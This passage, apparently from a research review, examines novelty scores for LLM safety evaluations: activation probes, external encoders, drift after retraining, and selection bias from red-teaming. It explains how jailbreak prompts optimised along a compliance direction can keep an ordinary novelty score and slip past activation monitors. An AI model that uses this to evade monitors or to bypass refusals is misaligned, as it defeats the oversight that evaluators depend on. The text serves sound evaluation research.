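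A score computed from the model's activations can't detect a difference that the activations don't contain, but an encoder with different training might represent it. T3 uses three such encoders, and a prompt optimised to look normal in the guarded model's activations would still have to look normal in theirs.

An external score also stays the same when the developer retrains the model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, notes that checks on text are easier to reuse across models, while checks on activations are tied to one version of one model. So an evaluator comparing two versions can use the same external scores for both.

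The benefit of using two scores depends on how often they make the same mistakes. If each misses 10% of harmful prompts, 1% get past both when the errors are independent, and 5.5% when the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

Some correlation is likely because encoders and language models learn from similar text. Most conventional scores computed from an encoder's vectors rated plainly worded harmful requests as more normal than safe prompts. Nikolenko and colleagues' entropy score, computed inside language models, did the same on JailbreakBench.

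The relatively low agreement between the Claude probe and an external classifier suggests that internal and external checks differ. The watermark experiments don't settle the question. Prompts tuned to evade a Qwen guard got past LlamaGuard 85% of the time, but this is weak evidence of a shared blind spot because LlamaGuard had missed 90% of the AutoDAN prompts without any such tuning.

Errors can also spread from one check to another through labels. Aremu and colleagues used a GPT model and a Qwen guard to label harmful answers, and they acknowledge that their measurements may inherit those models' blind spots. A secret direction can't reveal a kind of harm that the labelling models missed.

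Using a different encoder may matter more than using a different formula. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) compared Mahalanobis distance with a more elaborate score that measures the local shape of the data, using 59 combinations of a model and a task without fine-tuning the models. As the models got larger, both scores improved and the gap between them almost disappeared. But the language tasks involved unsupported requests and text from other collections, not disguised harm. Larger encoders also helped conventional scores only a little in the T3 experiments.

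The main drawback of a separate encoder for an evaluator is that it can't show which prompts are familiar to the evaluated model. Suppose a model's safety training contains many harmful requests in plain English, and a test repeats them in Base64. An encoder that can't decode Base64 will place the test prompts far from the training data. But the model may decode Base64 easily and represent both versions in nearly the same way, in which case the encoder's score would overstate the test's novelty to the model. The score can also understate novelty if the encoder captures the meaning of a slang term and the model doesn't.

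### Noise from ordinary typing

Only the model's own activations can show how it represents a prompt, but these readings are noisy. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) replaced single letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard and compared the activations with and without the typo. In three language models, the activation vector at the affected token rotated by 43 to 56 degrees on average, while its length hardly changed. Less than 15% of the effect remained about ten tokens later.

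A score computed from only the last token is therefore most sensitive to errors near the end of a prompt. The next table gives rotations at the last token for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column converts each angle θ to the distance between unit vectors, 2 sin(θ/2), which is what the nearest-neighbour score measures.

| Change to the prompt | Tokens before the reading | Rotation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
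| Missing space | 10 | 3.4° | 0.06 |
| Neighbouring-key typo | 10 | 4.7° | 0.08 |
| Question mark replaced by full stop | 1 | 7.9° | 0.14 |
| Question mark replaced by slash | 1 | 26.4° | 0.46 |
| A different prompt altogether | – | 34.6° | 0.59 |

Most of these changes have a small effect compared with switching to another prompt, but mistyping the final punctuation mark as a slash has about three-quarters as much effect.

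This noise can reduce detection. With an average of about three typing slips per message, mostly near the end, a probe on the last token caught 85.4% of malicious prompts at a 1% false alarm rate, down from 97.4%. Probes that read the whole message lost at most half a percentage point, though they lost more when the errors were spread throughout the text. When David and colleagues added about 30 tokens of fixed text after the message and read the activations there, the loss fell to 0.6 points.

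They tested probes, not novelty scores, so the size of the effect on a novelty score is unknown. But if the reference prompts are tidy, typos will probably make real users' prompts look more unusual. This may be one reason Tehabsim and colleagues got so many false alarms on real traffic when they used thresholds set on purpose-written prompts.

The wording of the added text also affects how well a probe works. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) added text asking the model to sort the message into one of two classes. On Llama, this raised a probe's average AUROC by nearly 0.04 on collections it hadn't been trained on, and it worked almost as well when the classes were called "A" and "B". But an instruction to read the message carefully lowered AUROC on one collection from 0.83 to 0.63. Two evaluators could therefore get different results for the same prompt and model just because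 they added different text before reading the activations.

### What retraining does to distances

Retraining can change a model's activations for every prompt at once, whereas a typo affects only the prompt it appears in. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, studied this in RoBERTa, a small language model by current standards. Before fine-tuning, posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions, formed a single tight cluster, with the centres of the different topics only 1.5 degrees apart on average. After they fine-tuned the model to classify posts by topic, the centres were 91 degrees apart.

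Fine-tuning made some unfamiliar texts harder to detect. Before fine-tuning, Mahalanobis distance separated newsgroup posts from a collection of sentence pairs perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. Afterwards, the AUROC dropped to 0.945 because some unfamiliar texts fell into the gaps between the new topic clusters. With another training method, the AUROC was 0.955 after one pass through the data and 0.919 after ten.

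Fine-tuning had the opposite effect when the unfamiliar texts came from the same source as the familiar ones. AUROC rose from 0.550 to 0.877 for news stories on topics that Uppaal and colleagues had left out of the training. The training had taught the model to separate topics, which also helped it separate new ones. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* reports that performance in vision models can also change sharply with the type of fine-tuning.

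Later research on larger language models has mostly looked at probes. Duan trained probes on two models and applied them unchanged after each model had been updated. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases when the parameters were stored with less precision, but in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still there but in a different direction.

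*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes faster drift in a model that was still in training. Probe performance fell to near chance within 1,500 more steps. Reversing a rotation undid about half of the drift, and undoing the rest required a transformation that also changed the shape of the space. Neither kind of change affects Mahalanobis distance once the evaluator recomputes the mean and covariance on the new model, but stretching the space still affects nearest-neighbour distance.

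A check can also stop working with almost no change in AUROC. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of benign prompts, then kept both probe and threshold fixed while the model changed. They made 18 comparisons before and after public updates. The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten of them, with the largest rise from 1.01% to 15.12%. In one other, it fell by more than half, and the share of harmful prompts caught dropped from 74% to 37%. AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in every comparison.

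This can happen because AUROC depends only on how prompts rank against one another. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the ranking stays the same but more benign prompts cross the threshold. Duan's criteria, which use AUROC, therefore flagged none of the 18 comparisons.

Mahalanobis distance could be even more sensitive to an update, because it adds up small changes across thousands of directions. In the earlier example with 4,096 directions and Gaussian activations, suppose an update increases the variance of benign prompts by 5% in every direction. If the evaluator keeps the old mean, covariance and threshold, the average squared distance rises from 4,096 to about 4,301. A threshold that used to flag 1% of benign prompts would then flag nearly half of them.

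Shire and Kim reset their thresholds without new labels by running stored benign prompts through the updated model, which brought the average false alarm rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. An operator could do the same for a novelty score after recomputing the reference statistics. But the score might no longer catch the same harmful prompts, since fine-tuning can change which unfamiliar texts stand out.

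## What a novelty score can and cannot show in a safety evaluation

In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) argue that language models should be tested on problems they have never seen. Machine learning researchers traditionally draw training and test examples from the same source, so a high score may show only that a model can handle examples like those it was trained on. Sculley and colleagues want evaluators to leave out any test item that is too similar to something the model has already seen. They admit that this is very hard to guarantee, because developers train models on enormous amounts of text whose contents are difficult to determine.

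The argument applies to refusals too, since declining a familiar request is weak evidence of how a model handles others. Sculley and colleagues leave open what counts as "similar" and how close is "too close". A novelty score seems to settle the first question with a distance and the second with a threshold. The evaluator could then compare the rate of harmful answers on familiar prompts with the rate on novel ones.

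### Familiarity and coverage

An evaluator might take a low novelty score as evidence of familiarity, meaning that the model represents the prompt as it represents the reference prompts, or of coverage, meaning that safety training included prompts of this kind. The score measures familiarity, as far as one distance at one layer can, but the evaluator usually wants to know about coverage.

Familiarity is often reasonable evidence that prompts of this kind were covered, but whether they were can depend on what counts as the same kind. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes to recognise malicious prompts from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 collections. AUROC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, but fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole collection at a time.

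Two of the collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, consist mainly of direct harmful requests. The probes classified 71% of these prompts correctly when only one of the two collections was held out of training at a time, but 45% when both were held out. So whether the training "covered" HarmBench depends on whether you count it as a separate kind of prompt or as more of what AdvBench contains. The experiment tested probes, but evaluators face the same choice when they decide whether safety training covered a request.

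Activations also strongly reflect which collection a prompt came from. A classifier that Fomin trained on the activations identified the collection correctly 89% of the time. Prompts from the same collection had an average similarity of 0.75, compared with 0.66 for prompts from different collections. A test prompt could therefore score as familiar because its format matches the reference set, even if it asks for a kind of harm that safety training did not cover.

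Some evaluators might try to prove the narrower claim that a particular prompt was in the training data. Researchers call this membership inference, and the usual sign is a low loss, which means the model gives the text a high likelihood. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das et al., 2024) argues that such a test can't provide convincing evidence about a commercial model, because nobody can work out how often it would be wrong. To find out, you would have to retrain the model without the text.

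Testing the model on other texts it never saw doesn't establish the false positive rate for the target text. In an example from Zhang, Das and colleagues, a model that never saw the target text still has a 50% chance of a low loss on it, but its loss on every other unseen text is high. If low loss is taken as a sign that the model saw a text, checks on the other texts would suggest a false positive rate of zero, when the rate for the target text is 50%.

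Safety training can cover a kind of request without containing a given prompt. A high likelihood can't prove that the training did either, since a prompt can have a high likelihood simply because it is ordinary English.

### How an optimised prompt separates the two claims

Optimisation can make the familiarity claim true while leaving the coverage claim false. For example, a model's decision to refuse might depend mostly on one direction in its activations. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on why attacks on language models succeed, describes a roughly similar finding, that successful jailbreaks move a harmful prompt's activations towards a direction that leads to compliance.

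In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions, moving a prompt six standard deviations along the refusal direction would add only 36 to its expected squared Mahalanobis distance, and that distance already varies by about 90 among reference prompts. An optimiser can cancel this increase by bringing the prompt less than 1% closer to the mean in the other directions. The final prompt then gets an ordinary score, so by the evaluator's measure the model represents it like the reference prompts. But the model answers it, and the wording that moved it along the refusal direction may be unlike anything in the safety training.

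If the reference set is safety training data that also contains harmless prompts with helpful answers, a harmful prompt can score as familiar because its activations are close to those of the harmless prompts. Training would then have taught the model to be helpful on prompts with similar activations. An evaluator can avoid this particular problem by limiting the reference set to prompts the model learned to refuse.

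No published study appears to have used a self-referential score to sort optimised safety prompts into familiar and novel ones. Bailey and colleagues showed that optimised prompts can get past novelty scores used as alarms, so scores used to measure distance could plausibly have the same problem. The nearest work on evaluation is probably Fomin's. One of its baselines classified prompts by their Mahalanobis distance to the malicious and benign training prompts and was right 76% of the time, compared with 82% for the linear probe. However, all the attacks came from existing collections, and Fomin states that the experiments do not measure robustness to adaptive attackers. The size of the distortion in a real safety evaluation is therefore unknown, and the numbers in the next example are invented.

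### What 100 optimised prompts can do to a result

An evaluator tests a model on 1,000 harmful prompts. The model fails to refuse 2% of the half that score as familiar and 20% of the half that score as novel. The evaluator would naturally conclude that the model's refusals are much less reliable on requests unlike its safety training.

Now somebody adds 100 optimised prompts, and the model fails on 90 of them. The result depends almost entirely on the new prompts' novelty scores.

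| Test set | Failures on familiar prompts | Failures on novel prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 1,000 prompts | 10 of 500 (2%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 18 points |
| With 100 optimised prompts, all scoring as familiar | 100 of 600 (16.7%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 3.3 points |
| With 100 optimised prompts, half scoring as familiar | 55 of 550 (10%) | 145 of 550 (26.4%) | 16.4 points |
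| With 100 optimised prompts, all scoring as novel | 10 of 500 (2%) | 190 of 600 (31.7%) | 29.7 points |

If the optimised prompts score as familiar, the effect of novelty nearly disappears. The remaining difference of 3.3 points would turn up about 15% of the time in groups of this size if novelty made no difference. With 129 optimised prompts instead of 100, the two rates would be equal. With 200, the familiar prompts would look more dangerous than the novel ones, at 27% compared with 20%.

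Failure rates of 16.7% and 20% could lead an evaluator to either of two wrong conclusions about the original 1,000 prompts, for which nothing has changed: that safety training works about as well on new kinds of request as on old ones, or that it fails badly even on the requests it covered. The evaluator can't detect the error from the overall failure rate, which is 18.2% however the optimised prompts score.

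Putting the optimised prompts in the novel group is also misleading, because the 31.7% failure rate then combines a 20% rate on ordinary unfamiliar requests with a 90% rate on optimised prompts. A developer might respond by adding more varied requests to the safety training, which could reduce failures on the ordinary requests but do little about the optimised prompts.

The model did produce the 90 failures on familiar-looking prompts, and the 16.7% accurately describes the enlarged test set. But the comparison is supposed to show how failure changes with novelty, and it can only do that if nobody chose the prompts for having both a low score and a harmful answer.

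### Selection without an attacker

The same distortion can happen even when nobody is trying to beat the score. Many evaluators use red teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke harmful answers, and keep the prompts that work. They may also discard prompts that look odd, so that the test resembles real use.

Suppose a red-teaming program tries 10,000 prompts, half of them familiar and half novel, with the same failure rates as before. It gets harmful answers from 100 familiar prompts and 1,000 novel ones, and keeps those 1,100. A filter then discards the prompts that score as novel, leaving the 100 familiar ones, all of which produce harmful answers. If the evaluator adds these to the original test set, the failure rates become 18.3% on familiar prompts and 20% on novel ones, almost the same as with the optimised prompts.

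Each step also distorts the result on its own. Without the filter, all 1,100 successes would go into the test set, and the rates would be 18.3% and 73.3%. The filter can select misleading prompts even without the preference for successes. Suppose the evaluator writes many requests of a kind that safety training never covered and keeps the 100 that look most familiar. If the model fails on 20% of them, the rate for familiar prompts rises from 2% to 5%, and every added failure comes from a gap in that training.

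Likelihood scores can also mislead when evaluators ask the model under test to write or reword some of the prompts. The model will tend to produce text to which it assigns high likelihood, so those prompts may score as familiar whatever the request.

Repeated attempts can have the same effect. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined published comparisons of jailbreaks and found that some of the success rates measured different things. In one case, researchers reported that their method succeeded on 89% of requests and a rival on 31%. They had sampled 392 answers per request for their own method and kept the one that looked most harmful, but sampled only one for the rival. With that many tries, even a method that rarely succeeds on a single try is likely to succeed at least once.

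Chouldechova and colleagues also took 160 requests from another study and sent each one to a Llama 2 model 50 times without a jailbreak. At a setting that made the answers highly random, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once, close to the 88% reported for the best jailbreak in that study. The 83% figure is weak evidence of danger, because some of the requests were for things like tips on using adult dating apps.

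In the worked example, an evaluator who tried each familiar prompt ten times and each novel prompt only once would hide the effect of novelty. A familiar prompt with a 2% chance of failure per attempt fails at least once in ten attempts about 18% of the time, so the two groups would again look almost the same.

### Recording where prompts came from

An evaluator can undo much of this distortion if someone kept records. For the red-teaming program above, the log would show 5,000 familiar prompts and 100 failures, so the evaluator could recover the 2% rate. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that such problems are often impossible to correct afterwards without very detailed logs. They ran their own experiments because the data others had saved wasn't detailed enough.

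A useful record includes who or what wrote each prompt, how many attempts came before it, and which prompts the evaluator discarded. It also includes whether the writer saw the model's answers, which would let them select prompts the model fails on, and whether they saw the novelty score, which would let them select prompts that score as familiar.

The way prompts are made can affect an evaluation's results even when nobody selects them for novelty or familiarity. *SSP-Bench* (2026) measured how often models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, using both a fixed set of prompts and newly generated ones. The models' rankings were broadly similar on both, but GPT-4o fell from third place to ninth and Grok 4 rose from sixth to third. An evaluator who mixed the two kinds of prompt without labelling them couldn't have detected these shifts.

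Records can't show whether a prompt of unknown origin, such as a jailbreak copied from a website, was optimised. It's safer to label these prompts as unknown than to assume that nobody optimised them.

An evaluator who knows which prompts are optimised can report them separately. The worked example then has three results: 2% on ordinary familiar prompts, 20% on ordinary novel ones and 90% on optimised ones. The evaluator can still report the novelty scores of the optimised prompts to show how well the optimisation hid them.

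Separate reporting also makes it easier to notice mistakes by the judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer is harmful. If the true failure rate is α, the measured rate is on average

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly counts as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time, but the judge's errors produce measured rates of 46% and 60%.

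Judges may make such errors especially often on optimised prompts, because gibberish strings can confuse a model into rambling answers that a judge mistakes for harmful ones. Suppose the judge recognises every harmful answer but also counts 60% of the harmless answers to optimised prompts as harmful. A true failure rate of 75% would then produce, on average, the 90 failures in the example. To measure the judge's error rates, someone has to check a sample of answers by hand, separately for each group of prompts.

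### Choosing the score before the prompts

Computing a novelty score involves many choices, including the layer, the token, the reference set, the formula and the threshold. An evaluator who makes these choices after seeing the results can pick the version that gives the most interesting result, perhaps without meaning to. If novelty had no effect and the evaluator tried 20 independent versions of the score, there would be a 64% chance that at least one showed an effect at the usual 5% significance level. Different versions of a score are usually related, so the real chance would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%.

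Research on probes suggests that the choice of layer and token matters a great deal. Fomin read the activations at the last token of the user's message and at the last token of the whole formatted prompt. Switching from the first to the second raised accuracy on HarmBench from 43% to 65%, but lowered it from 71% to 29% on a collection of attacks hidden in emails. No combination of layer and token was best for every collection.

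Evaluators also have to use the same wording for any text they add after the prompt. In David and Fomin's experiments, asking the model to classify each message by its length lowered a probe's average AUROC by 1.6 points on Llama but raised it by 3.1 points on Gemma.

Finalizing the score before testing stops evaluators from fitting it to the results, but it also makes it easier for anyone who knows the score to write prompts to suit it. The evaluator has to hide the score from the people and programs that build the test set, and should keep records showing that they never saw it. Even then, the test may be unfair, because a general preference for fluent or typical prompts can indirectly select for low scores.

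### Comparing with an outside score

An optimiser that works on one model's activations won't necessarily fool a separate encoder, so disagreement between the model and the encoder is a useful warning of optimisation. It isn't proof, because the two can also disagree for ordinary reasons.

| Model's own activations | Separate encoder | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | The prompt resembles the safety training data, or both scores miss what is new about it |
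| Familiar | Unusual | Somebody optimised the prompt against this model, or the model easily reads an encoding that the encoder can't |
| Unusual | Familiar | The model doesn't know a slang term, or a typo near the end of the prompt disturbed its activations |
| Unusual | Unusual | The request is new, or only its wording or format is |

In the worked example, an encoder that the optimisation didn't affect would probably move many of the 100 prompts from the familiar group to the second row of the table. The evaluator could then review those prompts by hand.

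Membership inference uses a similar comparison. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) treats a text's high probability as a sign that the model was trained on it only if that probability is high compared with those from other models, called reference models. Suppose the evaluated model gives a prompt an average token log-likelihood of −2.0. If reference models give it −2.1, the prompt is probably ordinary English. If they give it −4.0, something about the evaluated model makes the prompt unusually predictable.

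Training on the prompt would explain that gap, but so would optimising the prompt against this model. An evaluator can't tell from the likelihoods which of these happened, and a refusal would mean something quite different in each case. The records of how each prompt was made are better evidence.

Good reference models are also hard to get. They should resemble the evaluated model in everything except whether the text in question was in their training data. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) points out that an auditor who faces a single deployed model can't train others like it, which rules out the strongest tests. Public models can serve as substitutes, but they differ in training data, size and tokenization, and any of these differences could produce a gap.

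### Planting prompts

An evaluator can test a novelty score on prompts that the safety training is known not to have covered. Suppose the evaluator writes 200 prompts that the developer has never seen, about kinds of harm that the developer confirms were not in the safety training. If 60 of them score as familiar, a familiar score is poor evidence that the safety training covered a given kind of harm.

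Prompts that are certainly new can be hard to produce. Sculley and colleagues worked at Kaggle, which runs AI competitions, so they have an interest in recommending competitions as a template for evaluation, but they also have long experience of keeping test data secret. They describe one competition for which mathematicians wrote new problems, and another in which the organisers froze the submitted models for three months and then tested them on software bugs reported in the meantime. They advise evaluators to treat a test as compromised as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it to a model over a network. By that rule, evaluators can use planted prompts only once with a commercial model.

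New prompts may also differ from old ones in ways unrelated to training. Zhang, Das and colleagues note that texts written after a model's training mention later dates and events, so a test may detect the difference in period. Even tiny differences can be detectable. Sculley and colleagues describe a competition to find artificial signals planted in radio telescope recordings. The organisers had carefully matched the averages of the planted and real signals, but their software stored the planted ones with less numerical precision, and the resulting rounding differences were enough to identify them.

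Choosing the training text at random avoids the problem. Zhang, Das and colleagues build on a method in which a data owner picks one text at random from a set of equally suitable ones, and only the chosen text can enter the training data. An evaluator could similarly write 1,000 versions of a prompt that differ only in a random number, pick one at random and have the developer add only that one to the safety training. After training, the evaluator would rank all 1,000 by novelty score, from most to least familiar.

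If training on the chosen version had no effect on its score, it would be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so its chance of being among the first ten is at most 1%. For a set 𝒳 of versions and a cut-off at rank k, the chance of a false positive is

$$\text{FPR}\le\frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}.$$

The bound holds however the developer trained the model, and the model doesn't need retraining. But the evaluator must leave the chosen version of the prompt out of the reference set. Otherwise, in a nearest-neighbour score, the prompt's nearest neighbour would be itself, at distance zero.

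Evaluators can also compare groups of prompts, which could reveal a small effect that no single prompt shows clearly. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) compares the average log-probability of planted texts with that of matched control texts, and concludes that the model was trained on the planted texts only if a difference that large would rarely occur by chance.

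These methods test whether a score responds to particular prompts in the training data. Testing whether it responds to coverage would require randomly selecting whole kinds of request for training. For example, the evaluator could invent 40 harmless topics, and the developer could train a copy of the model to refuse requests on 20 of them, chosen at random. A score that measures coverage should rate new prompts on those 20 topics as more familiar than prompts on the other 20.

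The evaluator could then optimise prompts on the 20 untrained topics to look familiar and see how far the scores fall. Because the lottery determines which topics training covered, this would directly measure how much optimisation can distort the score. The developer would have to run an extra round of training, but nobody would have to write a dangerous prompt.

### Searching the training data

The most direct way to find out whether safety training covered a request is to look. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, searched the complete pre-training data of SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small language models whose developers published it. Their purpose was to measure how new the models' own writing was, but the method would also work for prompts. They define the novelty of a text y as its distance from the closest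 document d in the training data C,

$$\min_{d\in C}\big(1-\cos(\phi(y),\phi(d))\big),$$

where φ turns a text into a vector. Here φ is a separate text encoder, so the score is external, but its reference set is the evaluated model's actual training data.

An encoder finds the 100 passages closest to the text in a collection stored in pieces of 512 tokens. A slower, more precise model then compares the text with those passages part by part. Finally, Davydov and colleagues divide the similarity by the median for human writing of the same length and type that was not in the training data. A result of 1 means that the text is about as close to the training data as new human writing is.

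The last stage is necessary because search tools have biases, for example toward short documents. Suppose a short prompt has a similarity of 0.60 to its closest match and a long prompt has 0.45. If new human prompts typically score 0.60 when short and 0.30 when long, dividing by these typical scores gives calibrated results of 1.0 and 1.5. The long prompt is unusually close to the training data for its length, although its raw similarity is lower.

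One example question is what happens if you swallow chewing gum. A SmolLM2 model without instruction training replied that it isn't harmful, and this answer had a calibrated score of 4.88. The version trained to follow instructions warned of a possible blockage and scored 0.51. The first answer was therefore much closer to the training data than the human reference answers typically were, and the second was further away.

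Davydov and colleagues warn that their scores are relative and are not a tool for establishing where a text came from. The scores also depend on the encoder, which may place two requests far apart even though the model treats them alike. The search required about 20 terabytes of text and index files for two families of fairly small models. Safety training data is usually far smaller than pre-training data, so searching it should take much less storage and computation.

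Getting access to the safety training data is the harder problem, because developers of commercial models rarely publish it. A developer could run the search itself and give outside evaluators only the distances. The evaluators would have to trust the developer's search, but they could check it by including some planted prompts.

Even a perfect search wouldn't make it safe to pool all the prompts. It would place optimised gibberish far from anything in the training data, so the 100 optimised prompts in the worked example would join the novel group. The failure rates would then be 2% for the familiar group and 31.7% for the novel group. The evaluator would know that training hadn't covered the optimised prompts, but would still have to report them separately to learn that the model fails on 20% of ordinary novel requests.
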